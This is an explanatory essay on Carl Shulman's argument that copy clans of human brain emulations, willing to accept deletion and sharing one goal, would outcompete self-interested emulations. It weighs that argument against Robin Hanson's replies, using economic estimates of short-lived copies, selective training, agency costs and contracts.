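# Copy clans as superorganisms: brain emulations that share a goal and accept deletion

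## Brain emulation and the argument for superorganisms

Whole brain emulation is a proposed technology for running a human mind as software. Engineers would scan a person's brain in fine detail and build a computer model of it that would think, talk and work much as the person did. Nobody has yet done this for a human or any other animal. Economists and philosophers have still written about it for more than thirty years, partly because an employer could copy an emulated worker as easily as any other file. Carl Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, argued that copies of suitable people would give up their existence for aims they shared, and that groups of such copies would outcompete emulations who cared mainly about themselves. The economist Robin Hanson (2011), in *Shulman On Superorgs*, replied that property rights, contracts and trade would deliver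 most of the same gains at less cost.

### What emulation means and what it allows

The word "emulation" has a stricter sense than "simulation". *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) takes the distinction from a 2008 roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom. A simulation gives the same outputs as the brain for the same inputs, by whatever means. An emulation does so by reproducing the causal processes inside the brain, down to some chosen level of biological detail. The report's example of a simulation is a language model trained on somebody's diary. It can write in the diarist's style and repeat her opinions. Asked about a childhood memory she never wrote down, it will probably make one up, whereas an emulation would find the memory or report that it had none.

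Shulman's argument depends on the stricter sense of "emulation" because it concerns how a person would behave in circumstances no one has ever faced, such as learning that she is the four-hundredth copy and will be deleted at five o'clock. A model that only imitates her past behaviour gives little basis for predicting how she would respond.

Emulating a brain in software requires recording the activity of living neurons, mapping the connections between them, and building a model that fits both. Mapping at synaptic resolution destroys the brain. Technicians fix the tissue chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and image every slice, usually with an electron microscope. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) expects the first human scans to be destructive too, and expects the people scanned to be at the peak of their careers.

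Once the model runs, its operator can save and copy it, which nobody can do with a person. The complete state of an emulation is data, so the operator can store a snapshot and later restart the same mind from it, with the same memories and mood. Hanson thinks emulations could afford to save a snapshot at least every five subjective minutes, meaning minutes as the emulation experiences them. To copy the emulation, the operator loads a snapshot into blank hardware. The two minds are identical at that instant, then diverge as they have different experiences.

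An emulation's speed depends on how much hardware the operator rents. Hanson expects the cost of running an emulation to rise roughly in proportion to its speed, from a millionth of human speed to a million times human speed. On that estimate, a thousand copies at human speed cost about as much as one copy running a thousand times faster, which would experience an hour in 3.6 seconds. Deleting a copy means stopping it permanently and using its hardware for something else. In a reset, the operator replaces a copy that has been running with a fresh copy of its saved state.

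Editing is much harder. Hanson assumes that scientists will still understand brains poorly when the first emulations run, so they will have only a limited set of useful tweaks. He also doubts that anyone could easily merge two copies that have adapted to different tasks. Deleting a copy therefore destroys whatever it learned, unless it left notes or somebody saved its state first.

Suppose a firm scans a tax lawyer, gives the emulation another year of training and saves its state while she is rested and alert. The trained lawyer is the *template*, from which the firm makes its copies, and the snapshot is a *saved state*. Every emulation that descends from the original woman belongs to her *copy clan*, including any that started from an earlier snapshot and have never met the others. A *superorganism* is a group of emulations whose members are each ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's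 shared aims. The lawyer's copy clan would not be a superorganism if each copy wanted the fee for herself and resisted deletion.

Shulman wrote of groups of *related* emulations. Bostrom, a philosopher who restated the argument in *Superintelligence* (2014), did not require the emulations to be related. He defined a superorganism as a group whose members are all fully committed to a common goal. Common descent may make that commitment easier to get, but does not guarantee it. By this definition, a superorganism could include members of several clans, and a clan could contain several superorganisms or none.

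### Where brain emulation stands in late 2026

The largest whole brain mapped synapse by synapse is a fruit fly's. An international consortium published this map, or connectome, in September 2026. It covers the 166,700 neurons of a male fly's brain and nerve cord, and according to the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026), the reconstruction took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour. The FlyWire project had published a female fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons, in October 2024. Zanichelli and colleagues, whose survey runs to September 2025, also count about ten complete maps of the roundworm *C. elegans*, and whole larval zebrafish brains that had been imaged but were still being proofread. For mammals they found only fragments: a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex with about 120,000 neurons, and a similar volume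 of human cortex in which people had fully checked 104 of some 16,000 cells. A whole human brain has about 86 billion neurons. Researchers have also built working models of the worm and the fly. Worm models reproduce basic behaviours, and fly models predict how circuits for feeding and grooming respond. In March 2026 the company Eon Systems linked a model of about 140,000 fly neurons to a simulated body, which found food, stopped to clean itself and ate. Eon's own *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) says the model largely lacks learning, plasticity and internal states such as hunger. Other teams have run networks approaching the human brain in size, but with much simplified neurons and as tests of feasibility. Stanford researchers now plan a "digital twin" of the human brain. According to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026),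 they have yet to collect the data, which they plan to do over five years, and doubts remain about whether the project is feasible or useful.

Lifelike movement is weak evidence that a model is an emulation. In *The digital sphinx*, Tuthill and colleagues (2026) connected the wiring of a worm to the simulated body of a fly and trained an artificial neural network to turn the worm's motor signals into leg movements. The result walked very realistically, but they learned nothing about worms or flies from it. When virtual flies began playing video games online in September 2026, the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, looked at the demonstrations whose source he could find. Most did not run a full loop from sensation to movement. He points out that a connectome gives the number of synapses between two neurons but not their exact strength, their delays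 or the electrical properties of the cells. The gaps in current models matter for copy clans because a model that cannot learn and has no motives has no loyalties to test.

### How the idea developed

Hanson published an early essay on the economics of emulation, *If Uploads Come First*, in the magazine *Extropy* in 1994 ("upload" is an older word for an emulation). Shulman later drew on its idea that employers would keep making copies until wages fell to roughly the cost of the hardware. He also drew on its idea that an emulation might regard its own deletion as no worse than waking after a party with no memory of it, if a copy from the night before takes over.

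Shulman presented his argument at the Oxford Martin School on 27 January 2010, in a talk called *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence* (2010). The talk covered any intelligent software that people can copy, and its abstract compared groups of such programs to social insects and multicellular life. His seven-page paper of the same year, which he describes as a very brief sketch, concentrates on emulations. His main concern was how superorganisms might affect the world. A government that could staff its army, civil service and police with copies of one reliable saved state could keep a country under a liberal constitution or a permanent tyranny. Two such governments could set up joint inspection teams and enforce treaties that would otherwise fail. Shulman thought emulation would therefore make it easier to form a "singleton", Bostrom's term for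 a single authority able to settle the most important questions for the whole world.

Hanson replied on his blog in 2011. He found two arguments in the paper and thought both were weak. The broader one is that evolution in general leads to superorganisms, because coordination brings huge gains and shared values take little effort to maintain. The narrower one is that emulations in particular can share values easily and gain a lot by doing so. Hanson accepted that many workers in an emulation economy would be copies of one intensively trained emulation and would coordinate a little better as a result, but he saw no reason to expect the effect to reach much larger scales.

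Bostrom's version appeared three years later, in chapter 11 of *Superintelligence*. Hanson then described a whole society of emulations, or "ems", in *The Age of Em*, which he revised and enlarged in 2018. This society has much in common with Shulman's picture. Copies of the same original form clans, which trust their members more than people today trust their families, and most of the work is done by "spurs", copies that start at the beginning of the working day and end or retire by its close. Hanson and Shulman differ on what makes this arrangement work. In Hanson's account, a spur can accept its short life without any special devotion to its clan, much as a person today accepts the terms of a job.

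Judging by the pace of research at the time, Hanson also expected other kinds of AI to be less than halfway to human ability when the first ems appeared, which would leave a substantial period of high demand for em labour. But by late 2026 AI systems do expert work in software and mathematics, while brain emulation has reached only a partial model of a fly. Any future emulations will probably enter a labour market where other software is already established. This is a serious problem for Hanson's forecast of an em economy. It matters less for how copies of one person would treat each other, but it affects Shulman's claims about competition, because a superorganism would now have to outcompete AI systems as well as self-interested emulations.

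### The argument in five premises

Shulman does not number his steps, but the argument comes apart into five premises.

1. *Deletion without objection raises output.* If copies accept deletion, their operator can give each short task to a fresh copy in its best state. The operator can also try out training methods on thousands of copies and keep only the most successful.
2. *Shared goals remove the need for incentives.* Copies that all want the same outcome can work together without pay, supervision or the threat of a lawsuit to keep them in line.
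3. *Some people already hold views that would make them willing.* Their beliefs about personal identity, or their devotion to a cause, would lead copies of them to accept deletion.
4. *Resets keep copies alike.* An operator who replaces each copy after a limited time leaves it no chance to develop loyalties of its own.
5. *Competition favours groups like this.* When wages barely cover the rent on hardware, a lineage with even a modest advantage in productivity can outbid the others for the machines they all need.

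Shulman concludes that superorganisms would come to make up most of the emulation population unless a global authority could control the competition. He thinks a national ban would not be enough, because a country that allowed superorganisms could pull far ahead of its neighbours within weeks or months.

Shulman's definition of a superorganism refers only to what members are ready to do, so their reasons for accepting deletion can differ. One copy may believe that she survives as long as some sufficiently similar copy does. Another may regard deletion as death and accept it anyway, as a soldier might accept death for her country. The argument therefore doesn't depend on a particular theory of personal identity. However, it does not show that people who express these views in conversation would still act on them as copies, minutes before deletion. For that, Shulman relies on extensive testing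 of the copies.

Each premise can fail while the others hold. Most valuable work may depend on months of accumulated experience, in which case short-lived copies would add little even if they accepted deletion willingly. Copies with identical values may still coordinate quite poorly, as Hanson observes. The people most worth copying may also be the least willing to accept deletion, or resets may preserve loyalty only when they come too often for a copy to finish anything useful. Superorganisms might also form without taking over, because the law restrained them or because ordinary firms got similar results by contract.

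Shulman compares superorganisms mostly with emulations who would rather escape than face deletion, and against such rivals the advantage looks enormous. Hanson's alternative is an emulation who agrees to the terms of its life before it exists, including when that life ends. If enough templates would accept such a deal, self-interested copies could also do short tasks and be deleted on schedule, and a superorganism's only advantage would be any further savings from shared goals. The case for market dominance then depends on how large that remaining advantage is, and Shulman offers even a rough figure for only one of the gains, a severalfold increase in output on tasks that take less than about an hour.

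## What short-lived copies add to output

People do their best work for only a small part of the day. They tire, get distracted, get bored with repetition and spend about a third of their lives asleep. An emulation would inherit these limits, and its operator would keep renting hardware while it slept. Shulman proposes using fresh copies for short tasks, which would avoid much of this waste. His other proposal, selective training, would raise the worker's peak productivity.

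### Copying a worker at her best

A firm that emulated a tax lawyer would save her state regularly and measure how well she worked from each snapshot. Whenever a short job came in, it would start a copy from the best snapshot. It would delete the copy when the job was done and start a fresh one on the same hardware for the next job. Every copy would start rested and interested, and none would run long enough to get tired. The firm could also run hundreds of copies in the week before a filing deadline and none the week after.

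Suppose an ordinary emulation runs around the clock, works ten hours a day, and averages 80 per cent of its best rate while working. In 24 hours it does as much as it would in 8 hours at its peak, or a third of a peak hour's work per hour of hardware time. A copy that starts at its peak and runs for one hour does a full peak hour's work, three times as much for the same hardware time. Running both faster would not change the ratio, because hardware costs rise in proportion to speed.

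Most of this gain comes from not running a mind while it sleeps or relaxes. Cutting the 14 idle hours multiplies output by 2.4, and keeping the copy at its peak multiplies it by only a further 1.25. A new copy also has to learn what its job is. If that takes 15 minutes of its hour, its advantage over the ordinary emulation falls from a factor of 3 to 2.25, and if it takes 40 minutes, the advantage disappears.

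Briefing time favours longer runs. A copy could start rested, spend 15 minutes on its briefing, work the rest of a ten-hour day at an average of 80 per cent of its rested output, and be deleted before it needed sleep. On these assumptions it would produce slightly more than ten successive one-hour copies that each needed the same briefing, and the operator would delete one copy instead of ten.

| Arrangement | Peak hours of work per hardware hour | Ratio to the ordinary emulation |
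|---|---|---|
| Ordinary emulation, with sleep and leisure | 0.33 | 1 |
| One-hour copy, no briefing | 1.00 | 3 |
| One-hour copy, 15-minute briefing | 0.75 | 2.25 |
| Ten-hour copy, no briefing | 0.80 | 2.4 |
| Ten-hour copy, 15-minute briefing | 0.78 | 2.34 |

Hanson estimates that spurs cut costs by a factor of two or three, and simple arithmetic gives about the same result. He expects emulations to work perhaps 12 hours of each subjective day. Deleting a copy after those 12 hours would halve the cost of its work, because nobody would have to run it for the hours it doesn't work. The saving would be larger if productivity fell during the day. If an emulation averaged 80 per cent of its peak, replacing it with a series of copies that each worked only at their peak would cut the cost by a factor of 2.5. Hanson thinks many spur tasks would take about a subjective hour, and in the MIT Initiative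 on the Digital Economy's *Q&A with Robin Hanson* he says that most emulations would be spurs lasting only a few hours.

Hanson points out that a retired spur costs very little if it runs slowly. But a single machine running one-hour copies would turn out 8,760 of them a year, and running that many retirees at a thousandth of human speed would take almost nine times as much hardware as the work itself. At a millionth of human speed they would need less than one per cent as much, but each would experience only about 32 seconds a year. An operator could also store the finished copies without running them at all. Storage and such slow running are both much closer to deletion than to what people now call retirement, so an employer who relied on one-hour copies would need workers who did not much mind the difference between deletion and retirement.

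### What fatigue costs

The 80 per cent figure is only an assumption. Shulman cites three studies, on sleep loss, long shifts and rest breaks, to support the claim that output varies greatly.

Van Dongen and colleagues (2003), in *The Cumulative Cost of Additional Wakefulness*, studied 48 healthy adults in a laboratory. Some spent four, six or eight hours in bed each night for two weeks, and others went three nights without sleep. Among those allowed four or six hours, attention and memory got worse day after day, until they did as badly as people who had missed one or two nights. Yet they reported feeling only slightly sleepier. An employer who cut an emulation's sleep to get more work out of it would therefore soon lose output. The result also means that an operator looking for a worker's best state should test her instead of relying on how alert she says she feels.

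*Impact of Extended-Duration Shifts on Medical Errors, Adverse Events, and Attentional Failures* (Barger and colleagues, 2006) used 17,003 monthly reports from 2,737 hospital doctors in their first year of training in the United States. It compared different months for the same doctor. In months with one to four shifts of at least 24 hours, the odds that a doctor reported a significant error due to fatigue were 3.5 times as high as in months with none. With five or more such shifts, they were 7.5 times as high. The doctors reported their own errors and decided which ones to blame on tiredness, so the exact ratios deserve some caution.

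Neither study measures how far a well-rested person falls below her best during a normal working day, which is what the 80 per cent stands for. Research on rest breaks comes closer, but its results are mixed. In *Frequent Short Rest Breaks from Computer Work* (1997), Henning and colleagues prompted computer operators at two workplaces to take three 30-second breaks and one three-minute break every hour. Productivity improved among the 19 operators at the smaller site when they used the breaks to stretch, but not among the 73 at the larger site. *The Microstructure of Work* (2016) reported that unexpected breaks improved performance immediately afterwards only under certain conditions.

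Better evidence on output comes from British munitions factories in the First World War, where investigators recorded workers' weekly output. In *The Productivity of Working Hours* (2014), the economist John Pencavel found that output rose in proportion to hours up to about 49 hours a week and more slowly after that. People who worked 70 hours produced little more than people who worked 56. In *Recovery from work and the productivity of working hours* (2016), Pencavel examined neighbouring weeks. He hypothesised that a long week leaves too little time to recover, so the next week's work suffers.

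If output is proportional to hours at moderate workloads, fatigue reduces an ordinary worker's output less than Shulman supposes, at least in factory work. Weekly totals could still hide good and bad hours within each day. If the worker in the example averages 95 per cent of peak output instead of 80, the one-hour copy's advantage falls from 3 to about 2.5. For work that people can do well for only a couple of hours a day, the average might be nearer 50 per cent, which would raise the advantage to 4.8. "Severalfold" is therefore accurate for demanding mental work but somewhat too high for routine jobs.

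In either case, the calculation depends on emulations needing sleep. Bostrom makes the same argument for replacing tired workers with rested ones, and he states the same condition. If engineers changed the software so that emulations didn't need sleep, a self-concerned emulation could work almost continuously too, and peak-state copying would lose most of its advantage.

### How much work divides into short tasks

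A copy that lasts an hour can do only tasks that take an hour or less. Bostrom's example of suitable work is a shop assistant or customer service agent who, once trained, may need to remember new information for only twenty minutes. His opposite example is an author trying to write a book while forgetting each morning what she wrote the day before. Most professional work lies in between, and neither he nor Shulman estimates how much of it short-lived copies could do.

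The share of work that short-lived copies can do severely limits the overall gain. Suppose they are three times as productive as ordinary emulations on that work, and no better at anything else. If they can take over work that accounts for a fifth of a firm's hardware bill, the firm's output per hardware hour rises by about 15 per cent. If they can take over half, it rises by 50 per cent. To double its output, the firm would have to give them three quarters of its work.

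Shulman extends the method to longer jobs. The worker first learns what the job requires, the operator saves her state again, and copies from this new snapshot do the separate parts. The tax lawyer might spend two hours reading the papers for a company merger and then sleep for eight hours to recover, and the operator would save her state when she wakes. Those ten hours of preparation serve every copy the firm makes. If it needs 20 one-hour copies to answer 20 questions about the merger, it gets 20 peak hours of work from 30 hours of hardware, which is twice what an ordinary emulation would produce in that time. With 200 questions, the output is nearly 2.9 times that of an ordinary emulation.

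Using short-lived copies of a lawyer works well when the questions are independent, but badly when each answer changes what she should ask next. Each copy then has to read her predecessors' notes, which get longer as the job goes on. The operator could save a copy's state after she has read the notes, but that helps only if several copies will start from that point.

Ought, a research organisation, tested this kind of sequential work with human volunteers between September and November 2018 to learn whether people can solve hard problems by breaking them into self-contained pieces. The volunteers worked on puzzles from Project Euler, a website whose problems require both mathematical insight and a working computer program. The first player saw only the puzzle and had ten minutes to write notes in a shared document and code in a shared editor. A second player, who had seen none of this work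 before, then took over for ten minutes. The chain continued until someone computed the right answer.

The 103 programmers who volunteered started 40 puzzles, spent 48 hours on them and solved four. Ought estimated that a player working alone would need 20 to 90 minutes per puzzle. Even at 90 minutes each, 48 hours of solo work would have solved 32. The comparison is rough, because Ought did not run a matched solo group. The players were also new to the format, and 15 of the 40 chains had five turns or fewer. Ought concluded only that relay work by inexperienced players is probably less efficient than solo work on problems like these.

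The way the chains failed is more useful for judging short-lived copies than the failure rate. The 41 players in the longest chain made substantial progress but never found one wrong line of code, because nobody could understand the whole program in ten minutes. One participant later recalled opening a ten-page document with no clear next step, and said that in a few cases reading alone took the whole turn. This player felt most useful when someone earlier had set out a self-contained task, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. Players also learned to help their successors by labelling notes to show what was worth reading, and some used their turns only to tidy the document.

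Copies of one person should do considerably better than these volunteers because they would share training, vocabulary and a way of taking notes, and an operator would probably give them an hour or a day instead of ten minutes. They would still lose whatever a worker knows but hasn't thought to write down, such as a suspicion about where the fault lies.

Passing on more explanation may not always help either. In *Causal understanding is not necessary for the improvement of culturally evolving technology* (Derex et al., 2019), people took turns adjusting the weights on a wheel to make it roll faster down a track. The wheels improved along the chain, but the participants' understanding of them did not. When participants could also pass on their theories about how the wheel worked, the theories tended to narrow what the next person tried. A series of short-lived workers can therefore improve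 some work without understanding it very well, but only if each can see at once whether a change has helped, as they usually can't with a half-finished legal argument.

Hanson accepts that spurs, his term for short-lived copies, give up the chance to learn from their tasks, but he still expects them to do most of the work in an emulation economy. That seems plausible if the economy has reorganised its jobs around spurs, as factories reorganised craft work into short repeated operations. It is harder to believe for research, management and other jobs where people are valuable mainly for what they have learned in the past year.

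### Training many copies and keeping the best

Someone must first acquire the skills that short-lived copies start with. Shulman proposes using controlled experiments to find the best way to teach these skills. An operator makes thousands or millions of copies of one emulation, trains groups of them by different methods and tests them all. The operator then uses the best performers, or the methods that produced them, to make the next template, deletes the other copies, and repeats the process with a new generation on the same hardware.

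Shulman considers repeated training more important than peak-state copying because its gains accumulate. Starting every job with a rested copy raises output only once, while each round of training builds on the improved template from the last. If peak-state copying multiplies output by *m*, and each round of training adds a fraction *g*, output after *n* rounds is *m* × (1 + *g*)<sup>*n*</sup> times its original level.

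How large *g* might be depends on how much the trainees differ. Suppose a round of training leaves the average copy's output unchanged, but individual results are normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 2 per cent of output. The best of a thousand copies will be about 3.2 standard deviations above the average, a gain of 6.5 per cent. Ten such rounds would raise output by almost 90 per cent, and 18 would triple it, as much as peak-state copying achieves in the earlier example. Making a million copies per round instead of a thousand would use a thousand times the resources but increase the gain by only half, because the best of a million is about 4.9 standard deviations above the average.

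For the same reason, Hanson expects employers to want productivity to vary little among workers and a lot among trainees. An employer has to use all its workers, so the bad ones reduce its output. It keeps only the best trainee, who is likely to be better when trainees vary more.

In Bostrom's example, some customer service agents would run continuously for years, sleep included, with coaches and assessors to help them improve. The best would become templates for millions of fresh copies a day. At that scale, training takes very little hardware time per worker. A thousand trainees who each run for a subjective year use a thousand years of hardware time. If copies of the best trainee then do a million years of work, training has added 0.1 per cent to the hardware time used, so even a tiny improvement in their work makes up for it.

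Imperfect tests would slow the compounding, because the copy with the top score out of a thousand will partly have been lucky. If the correlation between test scores and real productivity is only 0.5, the gain per round in the example halves to about 3.2 per cent, and tripling output takes 35 rounds. Copies of one person who differ only in their latest training may also be very similar, which would leave the operator little to choose between.

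Age is another limit. Hanson expects productivity to peak at a subjective age of 50 or more, and expects that within a few subjective centuries minds will become too inflexible to compete. A template that remembered every round of training would eventually reach that point. An operator could avoid this by keeping the training methods that worked and applying them to a younger snapshot, but it would have to repeat the training.

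Shulman would experiment with the emulation software as well as with teaching, making changes that imitate the effects of drugs, brain surgery or different genes. He expects most changes to leave the copies mentally impaired or ill, and a few to make them more productive. He considers it essential to be able to delete the failed copies, because they would otherwise keep occupying the hardware needed for the next attempt.

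Ordinary training depends less on deletion than this argument suggests. An operator makes far fewer trainees than one-hour workers, so it could afford to let the unsuccessful ones retire. A thousand retirees running at a thousandth of human speed would need no more hardware than one worker at human speed. A firm whose trainees wanted to go on living could still train a thousand copies, promote one and retire the rest. It would struggle to find volunteers for experiments likely to damage their minds, and a group whose members would accept almost anything for a shared aim has a clear advantage there.

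How long that advantage lasts depends on what the experiments find. A teaching method that works for everybody will also work for a rival's template once the rival learns of it. Shulman expects other discoveries to depend on the peculiarities of the person copied, so they would be of little use to anyone else. The more such discoveries there are, the further ahead a superorganism could pull by continuing to experiment on copies of one person.

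## What shared goals save, and which coordination costs remain

Any clan whose members accept deletion could use rested copies and selective training, whatever else those members wanted. Shulman's second premise, that the copies all want the same outcome, adds a different saving, because such copies need nobody to keep them honest or hard-working. The size of this saving depends on how much organisations now lose through conflicts of interest, and on how much of that loss a good contract could prevent.

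### Agency costs in a team that shares its output

Economists use the term *agency costs* for what an organisation loses because its members pursue their own interests. Michael Jensen and William Meckling divided these costs into three parts in *Theory of the Firm* (1976). The first is what the owner spends on monitoring and incentives. The second is what the worker spends on guarantees of good conduct, such as an audit of her accounts. The third is the "residual loss", the value still lost because the worker's choices differ from those that would suit the owner best.

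Bengt Holmström (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, studied the loss that remains when outsiders can see what a team produces but not who contributed what. Suppose five lawyers share their fees equally, and each hour one of them works brings in $100. The work gets more tiring through the day, so a lawyer would need about $10 to make the first hour worth working, about $20 for the second, and so on. The team does best if everyone works ten hours, because the effort of any further hour would outweigh the $100 it brings in. But each lawyer keeps only $20 of every $100 she earns, so she stops after two hours.

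If the lawyers cared about one another, they would work longer. The table shows what happens when each lawyer values a dollar that goes to a colleague at nothing, 50 cents, or a full dollar.

| Value each lawyer puts on a colleague's dollar | Hours each works | Total fees | Fees minus the cost of effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | $1,000 | $900 |
| 50 cents | 6 | $3,000 | $2,100 |
| $1 | 10 | $5,000 | $2,500 |

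If members care fully about the group, the residual loss disappears without monitoring, but half as much concern recovers three quarters of it. If a team has *n* members and each values a colleague's dollar at *a* of her own, she acts as if she kept a fraction *m* = 1/*n* + *a*(1 − 1/*n*) of what she earns, and the team loses (1 − *m*)² of the value it could have produced. A team of a thousand selfish members would lose nearly all of that value, but it would lose only 1 per cent if they valued each other's dollars at 90 cents. Most of the saving in effort therefore doesn't require the total devotion that defines a superorganism.

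Selfish lawyers can also be given the right incentives. Holmström proved that no way of dividing the whole output among the members does this for all of them, but that letting an outsider keep the money can. The outsider pays out the full $5,000 if fees reach that amount and nothing if they fall short. Each lawyer then works ten hours as long as she expects the others to, because slacking would cost her a $1,000 share. The scheme is fragile because one member's honest mistake can leave everyone unpaid, and because the outsider gains by bribing one lawyer to work less. A firm that can count each lawyer's hours doesn't need the scheme, since it can pay her for them. Shared goals therefore save the most where nobody can tell who did what.

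Shulman also considers the temptation to copy oneself. A group that has paid for expensive training experiments must earn the money back. If the improved emulation makes as many copies of itself as it can, wages fall to the cost of the hardware and the profit disappears. Software companies protect their profits with patents and copyrights, but Shulman expects unprecedented incentives for piracy, because emulated labour would make up far more of a business's costs than any program does today. Members of a superorganism would not make extra copies, because they would all want the group to keep its profit, so the group would not need the courts to restrain them.

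### What a team with one goal still has to pay for

Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner worked out the theory of groups without conflicts of interest in *Economic Theory of Teams* (1972). The members of a team, as they define it, want the same outcome but know different things and control different actions. The problem is to choose who finds out what, who tells whom, and what each member does with her information, given that all of this takes resources.

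Two copies of the tax lawyer, for instance, serve different clients, and their firm has one appointment a day with a tax inspector. Each day, each client independently has a 50% chance of needing it. The appointment is worth $1,000 to a client who needs it, but if both copies book it, the inspector sees neither client. If the copies don't talk, they average at most $500 a day, whether one of them always has the right to the slot or each books it whenever her client needs it. If they talk, exactly one of them can book whenever at least one client needs the appointment, which happens on three days in four, so they can average $750. Talking is therefore worth up to $250 a day, and they should stay silent if it costs more than that.

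Both copies in this example want the same thing, but they lose money because each can see only her own client. Having the same character does not let either copy know what the other has seen, and it can even make coordination harder. On days when both clients need the appointment, two equally polite copies might each give way to the other. The firm would need an arbitrary rule, such as giving priority to the copy with the lower number.

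Luis Garicano's *Hierarchies and the Organization of Knowledge in Production* (2000) explains why a group whose members are all loyal might still want managers. In his model, some problems are more common than others, and learning to solve each kind takes effort. Teaching everyone everything would be wasteful, so front-line workers learn to solve the common problems and pass the rest up to specialists. If each front-line worker meets one problem an hour and passes on a tenth of them, a specialist who can handle four an hour can support 40 workers.

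Copying changes these sums, because a clan needs to provide training only once and every later copy starts with it. If better training halves the share of problems that front-line copies pass on, one specialist can support 80 of them. Copies also share a vocabulary, which should make each referral quicker. But training every copy in everything would still fail if one mind cannot hold it all. Hanson similarly argues that the copy who is best on average across many tasks may be much worse at each one than the best copy for that task. He also doubts that anyone could merge specialists back into a single mind, so a large clan would probably keep several trained versions of its original and spend resources on consultation between them.

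A team with one goal also still has to check its work, because even a loyal copy can misread a statute. *AGIs as collectives*, an essay on groups of copied AI systems, argues that members need structures and norms for sharing information however they collaborate, and that these structures are part of how the group solves a problem. The essay adds that a group can redesign its own structures far more easily than anyone can redesign a brain. For example, a clan that found a good way to divide up tax cases could start using it the same afternoon.

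### How large the saving might be

Nobody has measured total agency costs for an economy. The available figures cover parts of them, usually mixed with something else.

In *Guard Labor* (2006), Arjun Jayadev and Samuel Bowles counted the people whose work is to enforce rules and protect property. Their broad measure for the United States in 2002 was roughly a quarter of the labour force. It covers supervisors, private guards, police, prison staff and the military, and also prisoners and the unemployed, on the theory that the risk of joining them keeps workers in line. If shared goals freed all these people for productive work, the productive workforce would grow by a third. That is far too optimistic for a copy clan, because supervisors also plan, teach and pass on information, and soldiers protect against outsiders, whom the clan would still face. If shared goals freed only a quarter of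 guard labour, the gain would be about 8 per cent. But the count leaves out most auditors and lawyers, the hours everyone else spends on compliance, and the residual loss.

Edward Lazear's *Performance Pay and Productivity* (2000) comes closer to measuring the residual loss. When Safelite Glass, an American company, switched from paying its windscreen fitters by the hour to paying them per windscreen, output per worker rose by 44 per cent. Lazear attributed about half of this to the same people working harder, and most of the rest to the company attracting and keeping faster workers. Under hourly pay, a given workforce had therefore been producing about a fifth less than it could. But the firm recovered this loss by changing the pay scheme, without making workers care more about their work.

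Fraud is the most visible form of disloyalty. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (2024) estimates in *Occupational Fraud 2024* that the typical organisation loses 5 per cent of its revenue to fraud by its own people. This figure is the examiners' professional opinion, and it may be too high because they spend their careers looking at fraud. It also overstates the loss to society, since the thief usually ends up with the money, but it leaves out what honest firms spend on prevention.

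Family firms look like the nearest existing thing to a business run by a clan, and their record is discouraging. *How Do Family Ownership, Control and Management Affect Firm Value?* (Belén Villalonga and Raphael Amit, 2006) found that family ownership of large American companies went with higher value when the founder was still chief executive, or was chairman with a hired chief executive, but with lower value when a descendant was in charge. This may be because struggling firms turn to the family more often. To address this possibility, *Inside the Family Firm* (Morten Bennedsen and colleagues, 2007) used the sex of the departing chief executive's first child, which is unrelated to the firm's performance. Chief executives of Danish companies were more likely to hand over to a relative if their first child was a boy. The study found that handing over to a relative cut the firm's operating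 return on assets by at least four percentage points.

The usual explanation is that a family has few candidates and the best manager is rarely among them. A clan copied from an outstanding manager would not have that problem in the same form, although it would still have only one person's range of talents. Relatives also quarrel over inheritances and share only some of their goals, so family firms are weak evidence about a group with identical goals. They do show that the losses from choosing managers from a small pool can exceed the gains from kinship and trust.

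These figures overlap and cannot be added together. They suggest that perfectly shared goals would raise output by between 5 and 30 per cent in ordinary work, and by more where contributions are hard to see. This is much less than the severalfold gain Shulman expects from copying workers at their best. It would still help a group outbid its rivals for hardware, but it would not protect a group that improved slowly. A 15 per cent lead disappears in about 14 rounds of training if a rival gains one percentage point more in each.

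### Hanson's contracts

In *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson accepts that coordination is valuable but questions whether it requires shared values. He points out that farmers have long faced starvation if they could not get enough food from their land, and that more efficient farmers often displaced them. Property and trade were enough to make this system work. An emulation could similarly agree, before being copied, that the copy would start with certain resources and end when it could no longer pay for hardware. Hanson expects some selection for people who accept such deals peacefully, but much less than it would take to produce devotion to a superorganism.

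Hanson's second argument is that even a perfectly united clan would need property rights against other clans, whose members might rob or enslave its own. Once courts and police exist for that purpose, using them between copies of the same person costs little extra. Keeping values shared takes a lot of work, because parts of a large system adapt to different circumstances and their values may change as they do. Somebody then has to find and remove the differences. Hanson also notes that genetic and cultural evolution have already shaped people to fit into loyal teams. Pushing a mind further in that direction would probably weaken something else, such as mental agility.

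A contract of this kind would work well for terms the operator can enforce without a judge having to work out what the copy was thinking. The operator controls the hardware, so it can enforce a deletion date by ending the run, without the copy's cooperation. It can also fix her starting budget, collect an agreed share of her fees before she receives them, and limit what she can send out.

Effort and honesty are harder to enforce. A copy who reviews a merger for an hour may skim the last file, keep a doubt to herself, or leave careless notes for her successor. Human employers handle this partly by checking some of the work and threatening to dismiss people. But a copy who will be deleted at the end of the hour has no reason to fear dismissal or a later fine. Her employer could promise a bonus to the next copy or to the clan, but that will motivate her only if she cares about them. So Hanson's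 contract seems to work for short-lived workers only if they have a little of the fellow feeling it was meant to replace.

However, employers of copies could select careful workers instead of punishing careless ones. Suppose checking an hour of work takes half an hour. Checking every copy would add 50 per cent to the total working time, while checking one in fifty would add 1 per cent. Checking a sample of human workers tells an employer little about the rest. Copies from one saved state start out identical, so they have much the same tendency to cut corners on the same kind of job. If they do it a tenth of the time, an employer who checks 50 of them has only about a 0.5 per cent chance of finding no case. An employer who finds one can stop using that saved state. The 25 hours of checking are negligible when spread over a million later copies. Such selection could produce careful workers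 without any fear of punishment, and the employer need not know why they are careful.

The method fails for faults that nobody can recognise in time, such as tax advice that a court rejects six years later. It also fails if copies behave well only when they think someone might be checking. In such work, a copy who wants the client to do well is worth more than one who merely passes inspections, so shared goals keep an advantage that contracts cannot easily match.

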